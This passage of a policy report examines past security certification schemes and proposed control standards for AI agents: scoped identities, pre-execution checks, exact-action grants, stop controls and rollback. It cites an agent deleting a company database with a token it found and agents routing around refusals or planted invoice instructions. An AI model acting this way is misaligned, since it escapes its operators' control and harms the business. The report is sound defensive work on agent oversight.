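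The insurance may exaggerate the difference. Certified firms with turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, but some told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had better insurance. After an attack, those firms might claim on their other policy instead. Uncertified firms presumably chose to buy their insurance, perhaps because they expected to need it.

Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If certification did nothing, the 92% figure would mean that firms of the kind that certify were already about twelve times less likely to claim. And 35% of the firms certified mainly because government contracts required it, not out of caution. One large company said the scheme led it to notice 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life. Cyber Essentials probably reduces harm, but by an unknown amount.

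The government's evaluation can't provide that figure. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified, but did not match similar firms across the two groups or count breaches. It considered tracking organisations from before to after certification, but chose a quicker method. Among those using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and the rest couldn't tell. Low take-up also limits any national benefit. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate.

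A similar list for agents would be easy to write, and the five minimum controls Crane listed after the PocketOS deletion are close to one. But Cyber Essentials deals with outsiders trying to get in, whereas an agent is already inside with valid credentials. Of the five Cyber Essentials requirements, only the one on account access directly addresses what happened at PocketOS.

### PCI DSS

Card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) to protect card details held by shops and payment processors. Its 12 requirements include protecting stored data, monitoring access and testing security. The PCI Security Standards Council, a private body, maintains the standard, and contracts make it binding.

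Many companies do not fully comply, even though they could lose the ability to take cards. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* found that 11.1% of the organisations it assessed met every requirement in 2012 and 55.4% did in 2016. By 2019 the share had fallen to 27.9%, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

Verizon also investigated nearly 300 card-data breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time. This is unlikely to be chance, because if breaches were unrelated to compliance, even the low 2012 compliance rate would imply about 30 compliant organisations among the 300. But investigators who know a breach occurred have good reason to keep looking until they find a requirement the victim failed. The organisations Verizon assesses also tend to be large multinationals, which may not resemble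 the victims.

An earlier Verizon comparison found a smaller gap. Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010) reported that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. That is more believable than a standard that always works, but here too, well-run companies may be better at both compliance and security.

A company can also pass its assessment, fall out of compliance and then suffer a breach. Security Intelligence's *Verizon PCI Compliance Report Shows Most Companies Fail Assessments* (2015) reported that only 29% of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Counting such a company as non-compliant protects the standard's reputation but does little to help a customer who relied on the certificate.

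Some of the standard's checks were also weak. It relies partly on approved companies that scan websites for vulnerabilities. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six scanners and found that five broke the scanning guidelines and all six would have certified shopping sites that were still vulnerable.

PCI DSS shows that a private standard can spread without a law if one group controls something every business needs. No equivalent group controls access to everything agents use. Compliance also tends to lapse quickly, which is probably a bigger problem for agents than for shops because a company can change an agent's tools at any time.

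### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In 1983, eleven years after Anderson's Air Force study proposed the reference monitor, the US Defense Department published criteria for judging whether commercial products provided that kind of protection. The criteria, known as the Orange Book, set out a series of grades. A C2 system had to control users' access to files and keep an audit trail. A B1 system also had to label classified information and prevent programs from passing it to people without clearance. The highest grade, A1, required a verified design. A centre inside the National Security Agency graded the products.

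Vendors and evaluators soon disagreed about what the Orange Book's terms meant. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that a draft had named IBM's RACF, an access-control product, as an example of C2. Evaluators gave RACF the lower grade of C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. The final text contained no examples. Evaluators and vendors then argued about which parts of a system counted as "named objects" that needed access controls, and evaluators demanded design documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require for the lower grades. A standard for agents could cause similar disputes over the word "action", which might or might not include reading a file or asking another agent a question.

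Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of some products. Only 15 were in the top three grades, because few customers wanted systems that secure. The government had more success when it required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at that grade. The features C2 required are now common, though Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book before publication, doubts that the evaluations are the reason.

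The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 1999. A vendor states what its product does, an accredited laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. Ten of the 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products said the approved list did not have the current versions. *Faulty criteria* (Kash, 2007) reported that many products were nearly obsolete by the time they passed. Evaluations still routinely take months to years, and they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026).

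Officials told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly every product and that each evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But nobody had measured whether the fixes made the products safer in use, partly because nondisclosure agreements between vendors and laboratories made the data hard to collect. Lipner concludes that evaluated products did no better under attack than others.

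Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report more positive results in *sec-certs*. They used software to match thousands of Common Criteria certificates with a public vulnerability database, and found that products meeting certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and vendors that choose demanding requirements may write better software anyway. Janovsky and colleagues also note that researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels, including flaws that exposed private keys.

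Both findings are plausible, because an evaluation can lead to fixes for the flaws it covers while attackers use others. In Patel's example, researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by making a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line. A vendor can also leave important parts of a product outside the evaluation. For example, an agent vendor could get its payment checker certified while excluding the command line through which the agent can reach the bank directly.

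In 2014 the US scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited them to tests of specific features. Companies change agents far more often than they changed operating systems in the 1990s, so evaluating a whole agent this way would probably be even worse value. It makes more sense to evaluate a small checker that stays the same when the model changes.

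### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation has a standard built on that idea. Regulators normally want evidence that each piece of aircraft software will work as intended, which can be impossible to produce for a component such as a neural network that learns in flight. F3269, from the private standards organisation ASTM, lets a manufacturer put simpler, certifiable parts around the complex one instead. ASTM first published it for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the revision, describe the method, which they call run-time assurance. In a drone with a learning autopilot, it would work like this:

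1. The autopilot flies the drone in normal conditions.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data, so that a faulty reading does not mislead the other safety parts.
3. A safety monitor continuously compares the drone's behaviour with a preset threshold. It may also check the autopilot's commands directly.
4. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a simple program that climbs or ends the flight.
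5. A switch cuts off the autopilot's commands and sends the recovery function's commands instead.
6. The autopilot may take over again once the drone is back in normal conditions. The designer has to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The threshold must leave enough room to recover. Suppose a drone must stay above height *F* and is descending at speed *v*. If the system takes time *τ* to react and the recovery function can then slow the descent at rate *a*, it has to trigger by height

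*h* = *F* + *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a floor of 50 metres, a descent of 10 metres per second, a one-second delay and a slowing rate of 5 metres per second squared, the trigger height is 70 metres. A monitor that triggered only when the drone reached 50 metres would always be too late.

For every condition in which the complex component may operate, F3269 also requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must build it or prohibit operation in that condition. The safety parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex component would otherwise have needed.

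The approach in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the closest technical precedent for execution controls because it doesn't depend on understanding the complex component. It also avoids much of the delay that undermined the Common Criteria. The standard says manufacturers can upgrade the complex component after certification with few changes to the approval. A company could likewise replace the model in its accounts agent and keep the same certified payment checker.

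| Part | In the drone | For the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complex component | Learning autopilot | AI model |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data | Checks the supplier list and the day's payments |
| Safety monitor | Compares height with the threshold | Compares the proposed payment with the policy |
| Switch | Chooses whose commands to follow | Releases or withholds the payment |
| Recovery function | Climbs or ends the flight | Keeps the money in the account and alerts a person |

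There is more evidence that F3269 is a sensible design than that it reduces harm. Nagarajan and colleagues give examples, including a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, but they don't report accident rates. ASTM expects only that the method will help manufacturers gain acceptance for systems that are hard to certify by traditional means.

The comparison with agents works well for payments, because the amount and payee are measurable and refusing a payment leaves the money where it was. The agent is easier to control than a drone in one respect, since a payment can wait for approval while a falling drone can't stop.

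But many office tasks have no known safe state. If the accounts agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, another agent may pay it again. Continuing could also be unsafe if the agent is following a fraudster's instructions. An email can't be unsent. There is also no measurable limit, like a minimum height, that a monitor could use to judge whether an email reveals too much.

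Aircraft also tend to approach their limits gradually, which is why a threshold with a margin works. An agent can go from harmless activity to deleting a database in a single call, so its monitor has to check the call before it runs. An agent may also try another tool after a refusal, whereas an autopilot does not normally try to bypass the switch.

The coverage rule may therefore be the most useful part of F3269 to copy. A company that can't reliably tell whether a contract is acceptable, and can't cancel it, shouldn't let its agent sign contracts without a person's approval.

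### When standards seem to have worked

The first condition is that the requirements are few, specific and aimed at common failures. Cyber Essentials, which has five basic controls, meets this condition. In a Pye Tait Consulting survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had the broader ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of these controls. Requirements can also be too specific. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) explains that a standard detailed enough to tell people how to configure one product is soon obsolete and doesn't help with another. A rule that an agent can't approve its own deletions avoids this problem.

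Second, somebody with power over the market has to ask for the standard. Governments did this through contracts for Cyber Essentials and C2 systems, and card networks did it for PCI DSS. But pressure increases adoption much more reliably than it improves security. The Orange Book's higher grades offered more protection in theory, but vendors had little reason to build products that few customers wanted.

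Third, the check has to keep up with changes to the product. Annual renewal may be enough for a firewall, but PCI DSS shows how quickly compliance can lapse, and the Common Criteria often certified versions that customers no longer wanted. The best approach is in F3269, where only the small part that sets the limits is certified and the rest can change. This works only where the limits are measurable and the system can stop safely, so it suits an agent's payments and deletions much better than its emails.

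## What a standard would require before an action runs

Certifying a small checker, as aviation does, makes sense only if the standard specifies what it must check. For an AI agent, that includes who is acting, what the agent can reach, which actions need approval and what happens when a check fails. The best answers so far are spread across several documents from 2026, ranging from broad guidance to rules exact enough to run as software.

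### Which agents and tools are in scope

A list of a company's agents and the tools it has given them may not be enough to define the scope. At PocketOS, such a list would have looked harmless, because the agent deleted the database with a token it found in an unrelated file. A list is also of little use for an agent that operates a web browser. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that such an agent can do whatever a person can do by clicking and typing. The framework, now at version 1.5, is guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

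It is safer to start with the effects the company wants to control, such as money leaving its account, and work back to everything that can cause them. Wu and colleagues do this in EBL-Core, the specification they proposed in September 2026. Anyone who claims that a system follows it must state:

- which effects the system protects
- which components can produce those effects
- where those components check for permission
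- which components and keys the company trusts
- which other routes to the effect the company has closed
- which failures remain outside the design

For the accounts agent, the second item would include the payment tool, the bank's website and any script that holds the banking key.

A standard also has to say when an employee's experiment becomes an agent that the company must control. The World Economic Forum suggests that this happens when it starts to interact with company systems, work across teams or take actions with serious consequences. The first test is probably the most useful, because somebody usually has to grant access to those systems and can ask for the paperwork then. The Forum also suggests that companies list every connection an agent has through the Model Context Protocol, with its limits and the conditions for revoking it.

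### A name for the agent and a person behind it

When an agent pays an invoice through an employee's account, the bank's records show that the employee paid it. NIST argues in its August post that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

IMDA is more specific and says that other systems should be able to verify an agent's identity cryptographically, and that the identity should be traceable to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The company should issue all agent identities from one central system and record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user. Users can't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk with a €5,000 payment limit could not have an agent pay €7,500.

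It is less clear how long an agent's identity should last. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identifying details should be fixed or change with the task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) favours a short-lived identity that systems check at every critical operation. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, told NIST that the identity should persist while the permissions attached to it expire.

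SpruceID's arrangement seems better for the accounts agent. If the agent's identity changed with every invoice, an investigator would struggle to connect a series of bad payments. Expiring permissions already limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. A helper agent that exists for ten seconds hardly needs a permanent identity, but its records should still be traceable to the deployment that created it.

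NIST is still working on the question. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments received and invites more on a rolling basis. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's blog series on the subject in October.

Tracing actions to people also reduces their privacy. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NCCoE project would examine logs that link an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed agent identity at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, and asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. A bank needs to know that a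 company authorised a payment, but not which clerk asked for it. A standard could let the company keep the clerk's name and give the bank a reference number to use in a dispute.

### Access that fits the task

Knowing an agent's identity isn't enough to decide whether it may act. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares it to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. The agent also needs credentials that permit its current task and little else.

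An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. NIST points to existing specifications that can limit who can use a token and what it permits. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad permission, such as "make payments", with a narrow one, such as "pay this supplier up to €10,000". Proof-of-possession might have saved PocketOS's database, even with such a powerful token, if the key had not been in the same file. A standard for agents could simply require companies to use such mechanisms, which is an argument for extending what already exists.

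Delegation between agents needs a further rule. Under the World Economic Forum's proposal, an agent that acts on another agent's request has only the permissions that both of them hold:

effective permissions = *A*(caller) ∩ *A*(agent called).

Suppose one agent reads invoices and another makes payments. The invoice agent has no permission to pay, so it can't make the payment agent send money, whatever a fraudster has written in the invoice. But it can't start a legitimate payment either. The company would need a coordinator that holds both permissions and calls the payment agent. That coordinator should not read the raw invoice, or the fraudster could manipulate it instead.

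IMDA is stricter and says that an agent's authority should generally not be transferable. This is easier to check, but hard to reconcile with systems in which agents routinely create helpers. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the original limits along a chain of agents and narrow them at each step. That would make the Forum's rule more practical between companies, where neither side can look up the other's permissions.

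### Isolation of code and networks

Narrow permissions achieve little if an agent can run a program that bypasses them. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited network and data access for high-risk tasks such as running code. The accounts agent is safest without a command line. If it needs to run code to reconcile spreadsheets, it could work on copies of the files in an environment with no banking key or connection to the bank.

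NIST is particularly concerned about agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. Such an agent can open anything the employee can, and other systems can't distinguish the agent from the employee. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, but expects local agents to remain popular because developers find them convenient.

Companies can also isolate agents that they buy. In a case study that IMDA published, the drug company MSD confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's product by default. An accounts agent inside the invoicing software, for example, could not reach the payroll system. The drawback is that the agent can't work across the two systems until somebody approves the connection.

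### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

A standard could base its requirements for each action mainly on how much harm the action could do if it were wrong and whether anyone could undo it. Applying the same requirements to every action would either slow down harmless work or leave dangerous work unprotected.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, applied these questions to its internal IT requests, along with a third about whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software.

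A standard should judge whether someone can undo the consequences of an action, not just the change to a setting. Dayos's first group includes requests for access, on the grounds that the company can reverse them without lasting damage. That is too optimistic, because if the agent gives an intruder access to the payroll, the company can withdraw the access but the intruder will still know the salaries.

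The World Economic Forum would record the results in its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document with seven sections covering everything from the agent's purpose to the dates for renewing its authority. The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, it also records whether the action is reversible, what check it must pass, who approves it and where problems go. For the accounts agent, part of the profile might look like this:

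| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| Prepare a payment | Yes, until it goes out | Permitted |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €5,000 | Only if the supplier or bank cooperates | Permitted, within a daily cap |
| Pay an approved supplier more than €5,000 | Only if the supplier or bank cooperates | Conditional on a manager's approval |
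| Add a supplier | Yes, but not payments already made to it | Prohibited |

The Forum also suggests limiting what an agent may spend on its own operation, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large bills without making any payments. It considers this part of the profile ready for deployment only when a working technical control enforces each limit. Without those controls, the table would only state a policy, which the agent could ignore.

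### What an approval should contain

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that exceed limits set by individual users. The approval request should be short and state the risk clearly. For a payment, that presumably means showing the payee, amount, bank account and reason on one screen, with anything unusual at the top. IMDA suggests that companies could require a written justification for high-risk decisions, which would at least make it harder to approve them out of habit.

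The standard would also have to specify how long an approval lasts and what it covers. IMDA's framework gives the example of Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, where permission to edit files lasts for one session but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A developer might permanently allow a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later run the same command with an extra instruction at the end that writes a file. CodeBuddy can ask again, but only if its monitoring detects that the new command goes beyond what the developer approved.

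The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask a user for more information during a task. NIST also raises the danger that an agent could use this to request a password and then act as that user. The protocol warns against asking for sensitive information this way, and a standard could prohibit it.

### Microsoft's common format for checks

Companies often have to write these rules again for each software framework they use to build agents. Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 to avoid this. A company writes a manifest, a portable file that names its policies, the tools they cover and the points at which to apply them. ACS defines eight such points:

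| Point | What a policy could check for the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Startup | The agent's configuration |
| User input | The clerk's request |
| Before a model call | Everything about to reach the model |
| After a model call | The model's reply, before the harness acts on it |
| Before a tool call | The payee and amount |
| After a tool call | The text of an invoice, before the model reads it |
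| Final response | Whether the answer reveals confidential data |
| Shutdown | Whether the session's records are complete |

The check before a tool call matters most for payments because it can still stop a transfer. The check after a tool call is too late for that, but it is well suited to catching planted instructions. When the agent opens an email with a tool, a policy can examine the text before it reaches the model.

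At each point, the host (the software that runs the agent) sends ACS a snapshot of the relevant facts. ACS can add evidence from other sources, including a second model, before passing everything to the policy in a standard format. The policy returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. It can also have the host remove sensitive text.

Microsoft's example is an email agent that may not write to anyone outside the company. The policy checks the recipient's address in the proposed call and denies the call if the address is external. Python and Node.js (JavaScript) programs can load the same manifest and get the same result. Microsoft also tests that its .NET and Rust versions agree. A company could therefore move its agent to another framework and keep its rules.

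ACS can take account of what an agent has already done, which ordinary access control generally does not. In another of Microsoft's examples, an agent can safely use its access to the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary, but that access becomes dangerous once it has read a confidential document. A policy can forbid posting from then on, much like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

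But ACS keeps no state between checks, so to enforce a daily payment cap, the host must include the day's total in each snapshot. If the total is wrong, the verdict will be wrong. The host also has to carry out the verdict, and the company has to close any route that bypasses the host. Identity, isolation and audit come from Microsoft's wider Agent Governance Toolkit or from whatever else the company uses.

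The company also chooses the rules. A manifest that allows every payment can be valid, so a buyer would learn very little from a "uses ACS" label on a product. A safety standard could adopt the format, but it would have to add minimum rules, such as a check before every payment.

### When a check fails

A checker may lose its connection, receive contradictory records or be unable to reach an approver. Microsoft designed ACS to fail closed, meaning an action does not run if the policy or its evidence fails. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Wu and colleagues classify each piece of required evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts in favour of an action.

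Refusal by default suits payments, since most suppliers can wait an hour. But a fault in the checker can then stop all of a company's payments, so companies will want an emergency override. The standard should require that only a person can use the override, because it would otherwise be the easiest way for an agent to bypass the checker.

### Approval for one exact action

An agent can also change a payment after the check and before the bank receives it. Wu and colleagues wrote EBL-Core largely to close this gap. Its decision function can be written as

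*Γ*(*K*, *P*, *I*, *x*, *Ev*, *Ctx*, *t*) → (*d*, *r*, *π*).

The inputs are:

- *K*, the root policy, which contains rules that no department can override
- *P*, the operational policy, which a department can change
- *I*, the intent, a structured record of what someone has authorised
- *x*, the exact action, with every detail filled in
- *Ev*, the evidence, such as a manager's approval
- *Ctx*, the context, such as the account balance
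- *t*, the time

The function outputs a decision *d* to allow or deny, a reason *r*, and a derivation *π* that lets another program check how it reached the decision. It allows the action *x* only if the inputs are complete, *x* fits the intent, both policies permit *x*, and all the required evidence is valid.

A department can add restrictions but can't remove any. If Allow(*K*, *P*) is the set of actions that both policies permit, and ∅ is an empty operational policy, then

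Allow(*K*, *P*) ⊆ Allow(*K*, ∅).

The accounts department could lower a company-wide limit of €10,000 to €9,000, but it couldn't raise it to €12,000.

The same inputs must always produce the same decision and reason, so the function can't query a website, a clock or a language model during the decision. If the company wants to use a model's output, it has to get that output beforehand and include it in the inputs, where an auditor can see it.

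To pay, the agent needs both an "allow" decision and a grant, a permission that works once. The system records the decision and its conditions, and a separate component can then issue the grant from that record. The grant contains a digital fingerprint of the approved action. When the agent tries to use the grant, the system computes the fingerprint of the requested payment and compares it with the one in the grant. It also checks that the policies are unchanged and the evidence is still valid. The final check, the payment and the marking of the grant as used must happen as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between.

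### The invoice, with numbers

Wu and colleagues illustrate EBL-Core with a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Their limits work equally well for the accounts agent. Suppose a clerk authorises the agent at 10:00 to pay an approved supplier up to €10,000 from an account that holds €10,000. The spending limit is €10,000 for the whole company and €9,000 for the accounts department. The company requires evidence that the supplier is on its approved list and that the account has enough money. The department requires a manager's approval, which expires at 10:10.

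The invoice is for €7,500. At 10:02 every condition holds, so the function allows the payment and the agent receives a grant. If it uses the grant at 10:04, the supplier gets the money. The following table shows what happens if something goes wrong.

| What happens | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes €9,500 | The department's €9,000 limit | No grant |
| The agent proposes €10,500 | The clerk's €10,000 limit | No grant |
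| The payee changes after approval | The fingerprints must match | No payment |
| The agent first uses the grant at 10:12 | The manager's approval has expired | No payment without a new decision |
| The agent pays at 10:04 and tries again at 10:05 | A grant works once | No second payment |
| The invoice is false but names an approved supplier | None | The money goes out |

The €10,500 proposal breaks three limits, but EBL-Core gives only one main reason for each refusal. It checks the intent before either policy, so two products that follow it should both report that the payment exceeds what the clerk authorised. Their records are then much easier to compare after an incident.

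The protection against a second payment applies only to the grant. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice, the agent can ask for a new decision and a new grant. In this example, the balance check would block the second payment, because only €2,500 remains in the account. A company with more money could pay twice unless its policy required evidence that nobody had already paid the invoice with that number.

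### When the invoice itself is false

The approved-supplier list stops the simplest fraud, in which an invoice gives the fraudster's own bank account. It doesn't help if the fraudster has already persuaded an employee to change the supplier's account number on the list, or if a real supplier bills the company for goods it never delivered. In both cases the payment matches the intent and the manager's approval, and the evidence satisfies the rules.

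Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. EBL-Core can detect that somebody changed the payee after approval, but not that the original payee was a mistake. Evidence is "valid" when it has passed the tests in the policy, but those tests can't show that an approver was well informed or that a record is true.

Requiring a matching purchase order and a delivery record would stop many false invoices, but that depends more on good bookkeeping than on a standard for agents.

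### What the tests of EBL-Core leave open

Wu and colleagues' example program passed all its tests, including trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant. In 100 races between a request to use a grant and a request to revoke it, no payment followed a revocation.

Two parts of the program earlier disagreed about an empty payee field, which shows why such tests are worth running. One part treated the field as badly formed data, while the other treated it as a failure to match the intent. Separate companies would probably find many more such differences. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have tested this, because the program's decision-maker and verifier share some code and come from the same team.

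The trials also made the hardest requirement much easier to meet. The grants and the test payment were in one computer's memory, so a single lock could block every other request while the program checked the grant and made the payment. In practice, the company and its bank run separate systems. If the company marks a grant as used and then loses its connection, the supplier may go unpaid. If it waits for the bank's confirmation before marking the grant as used, a retry may pay the supplier twice. The bank would need to check the grant itself, or at least reject repeated requests with the same reference number. To require either, a standard would have to cover the bank as well as the agent's vendor.

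### What the sources agree on and what they dispute

Singapore's framework covers much more than EBL-Core but is far less exact. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits built into the system over instructions to the model. For example, access controls should block calls to tools the agent must not use, and the workflow should fix the order of steps in any procedure it must follow. IMDA accepts model-based checks for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, and wants closer monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

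Most of Singapore's guidance is advice on what organisations should consider, so an auditor would have trouble failing a company for ignoring it. EBL-Core gives an auditor definite answers, but only after somebody has decided what the agent is for and what it may do. The two fit together fairly well, since a standard could use Singapore's guidance to choose controls and adopt EBL-Core's rule that an approval covers one exact payment.

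On the basic point, the main sources agree: NIST, IMDA, the World Economic Forum, Microsoft and Wu and colleagues all want controls outside the model. All but Microsoft also call explicitly for narrow authority, and ACS at least lets a company set a clearance level for each tool. The disputes mostly concern how to apply these principles:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long does an agent's identity last? | A short time (Coalition for Secure AI) | Indefinitely, with permissions that expire (SpruceID) |
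| Can an agent pass on its authority? | Generally not (IMDA) | Yes, within the limits of both agents (World Economic Forum) |
| Who checks a serious action? | A person (IMDA) | A person or fixed rules in software (World Economic Forum) |
| What does one approval cover? | A session or a type of command (Tencent) | One exact action (Wu and colleagues) |

The Forum has the better argument about who should check payments, because software applies a limit the same way every time and people approve too many prompts without reading them. A person is more useful where no exact rule exists, for example in deciding whether to accept a new contract. A standard could require an independent check on every serious action and reserve human approval for cases that a rule can't settle.

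Approving one exact action at a time need not be slower than approving a whole session. In EBL-Core, software makes each decision, and a person is involved only if the policy requires one. Batches are harder to handle because EBL-Core's basic version has no grant that covers a group of payments. If a manager wanted to approve 40 invoices at once, the system would have to turn the list into 40 separate approvals. This creates extra work for the software vendor, but it prevents the agent from adding a 41st invoice after the manager has signed.

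## What a standard would require for stopping, undoing and recording actions

A payment can pass every check and still be wrong, and an agent can start making mistakes after hours of working well. A standard therefore also has to cover how people stop an agent, how much of its work they can undo, what the records show and whom the company tells. Recent guidance is consistent on most of the principles, but testers also need numbers to test against.

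### Who may stop an agent, and how fast

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. The companion report draws on a meeting in Singapore in May and on AI companies' published accounts of their own practices. One principle, interruptibility, is that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The stop control therefore has to be outside the model. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system, for example, forbid agents to disable the "back" key or the function that closes a program.

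Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. A clerk who notices strange payments, or an automatic monitor, should be able to halt the accounts agent without asking anyone, but neither should be able to restart it alone. In October 2026, three US agencies issued practices for handling incidents with agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting, but an agent that is losing money shouldn't keep running while somebody looks for an executive.

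The same practices call for ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", but a laboratory can't test "rapidly". Suppose an agent makes *r* = 20 calls a second, and *T* = 30 seconds pass between its first bad call and the moment the harness refuses any more. The number of further calls is

*N* = *rT* = 20 × 30 = 600.

If the agent has started four helpers that work at the same speed, and the stop takes just as long to reach them, the total is 3,000 calls. To allow no more than ten further calls from one agent, the company would have to cut the stopping time to half a second or slow the agent to one call every three seconds. A standard therefore needs a limit on stopping time, a limit on the rate of calls, or both. Limiting the rate of only payments and deletions would slow the work little, because the agent could still read invoices at full speed.

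The 30 seconds include noticing the problem, deciding to act and stopping the agent. A laboratory can measure only how long the stop takes to work. A product that halts an agent within one second of someone pressing the button would still allow 600 calls if nobody pressed it for 29 seconds.

Automatic monitors can react sooner, but Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch and restrain agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on such systems in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read. Some triggers don't need a model. For example, a harness could halt the accounts agent after five refused payments in a minute.

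Stopping time matters only for damage that builds up. At PocketOS a single call deleted everything, so no stop button would have helped.

### What a stop leaves behind

To avoid paying twice after a stop, the harness should record each action before sending it and mark it as complete when the bank confirms. Anything sent but not confirmed has an unknown result, so someone has to check with the bank before retrying it.

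A standard could define two kinds of stop. An immediate stop would block every new call the agent makes. An orderly stop would let the agent finish steps that belong together, such as recording a payment it has just made. The immediate stop is the safer default when someone suspects an attack, since a compromised agent could use the extra steps to do more harm.

The stop also has to reach every helper agent and scheduled task. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to find and restrict ways an agent's activity could persist, and to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. One way to enforce the stop is to make each helper renew its permission every few seconds. If the main agent stops or the network fails, the renewals stop and the helpers lose their permission.

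Live credentials need separate treatment, because halting the harness doesn't cancel an access token the agent has already copied elsewhere. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so a token with ten minutes left can still be used for ten minutes after the stop. The company should also cancel any approvals the agent has received but not used.

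A full shutdown is often unnecessary. Casper and Mindermann describe IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and in serious cases ends with a permanent shutdown. The accounts agent could lose its connection to the bank but continue to sort invoices. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that existing incident procedures are inadequate for AI, and that companies may suspend entire systems unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident has spread. Good records can help a company determine which systems are affected and suspend only those.

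### What people can undo

Restoring a snapshot returns a system to an earlier saved state. This works well for files and databases that the company controls. If the agent misfiles 300 invoices after noon, the company can restore the noon copy of its accounts, but its staff will lose everything they have entered since noon.

The bank's records don't change, however. If the agent paid a supplier at two o'clock, the restored accounts show the invoice as unpaid, and somebody may pay it again. A standard should therefore require the company to compare its accounts with the bank's after any restoration and before the agent restarts.

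A payment that has already gone out needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. A refund may not fully reverse the payment, because the supplier can refuse it or the bank can charge a fee. Compensating actions should pass the same checks as ordinary ones, since an agent with an unrestricted refund tool could use it to send money to a fraudster.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can do nothing about a leaked salary, so the only effective controls are those that apply before the disclosure.

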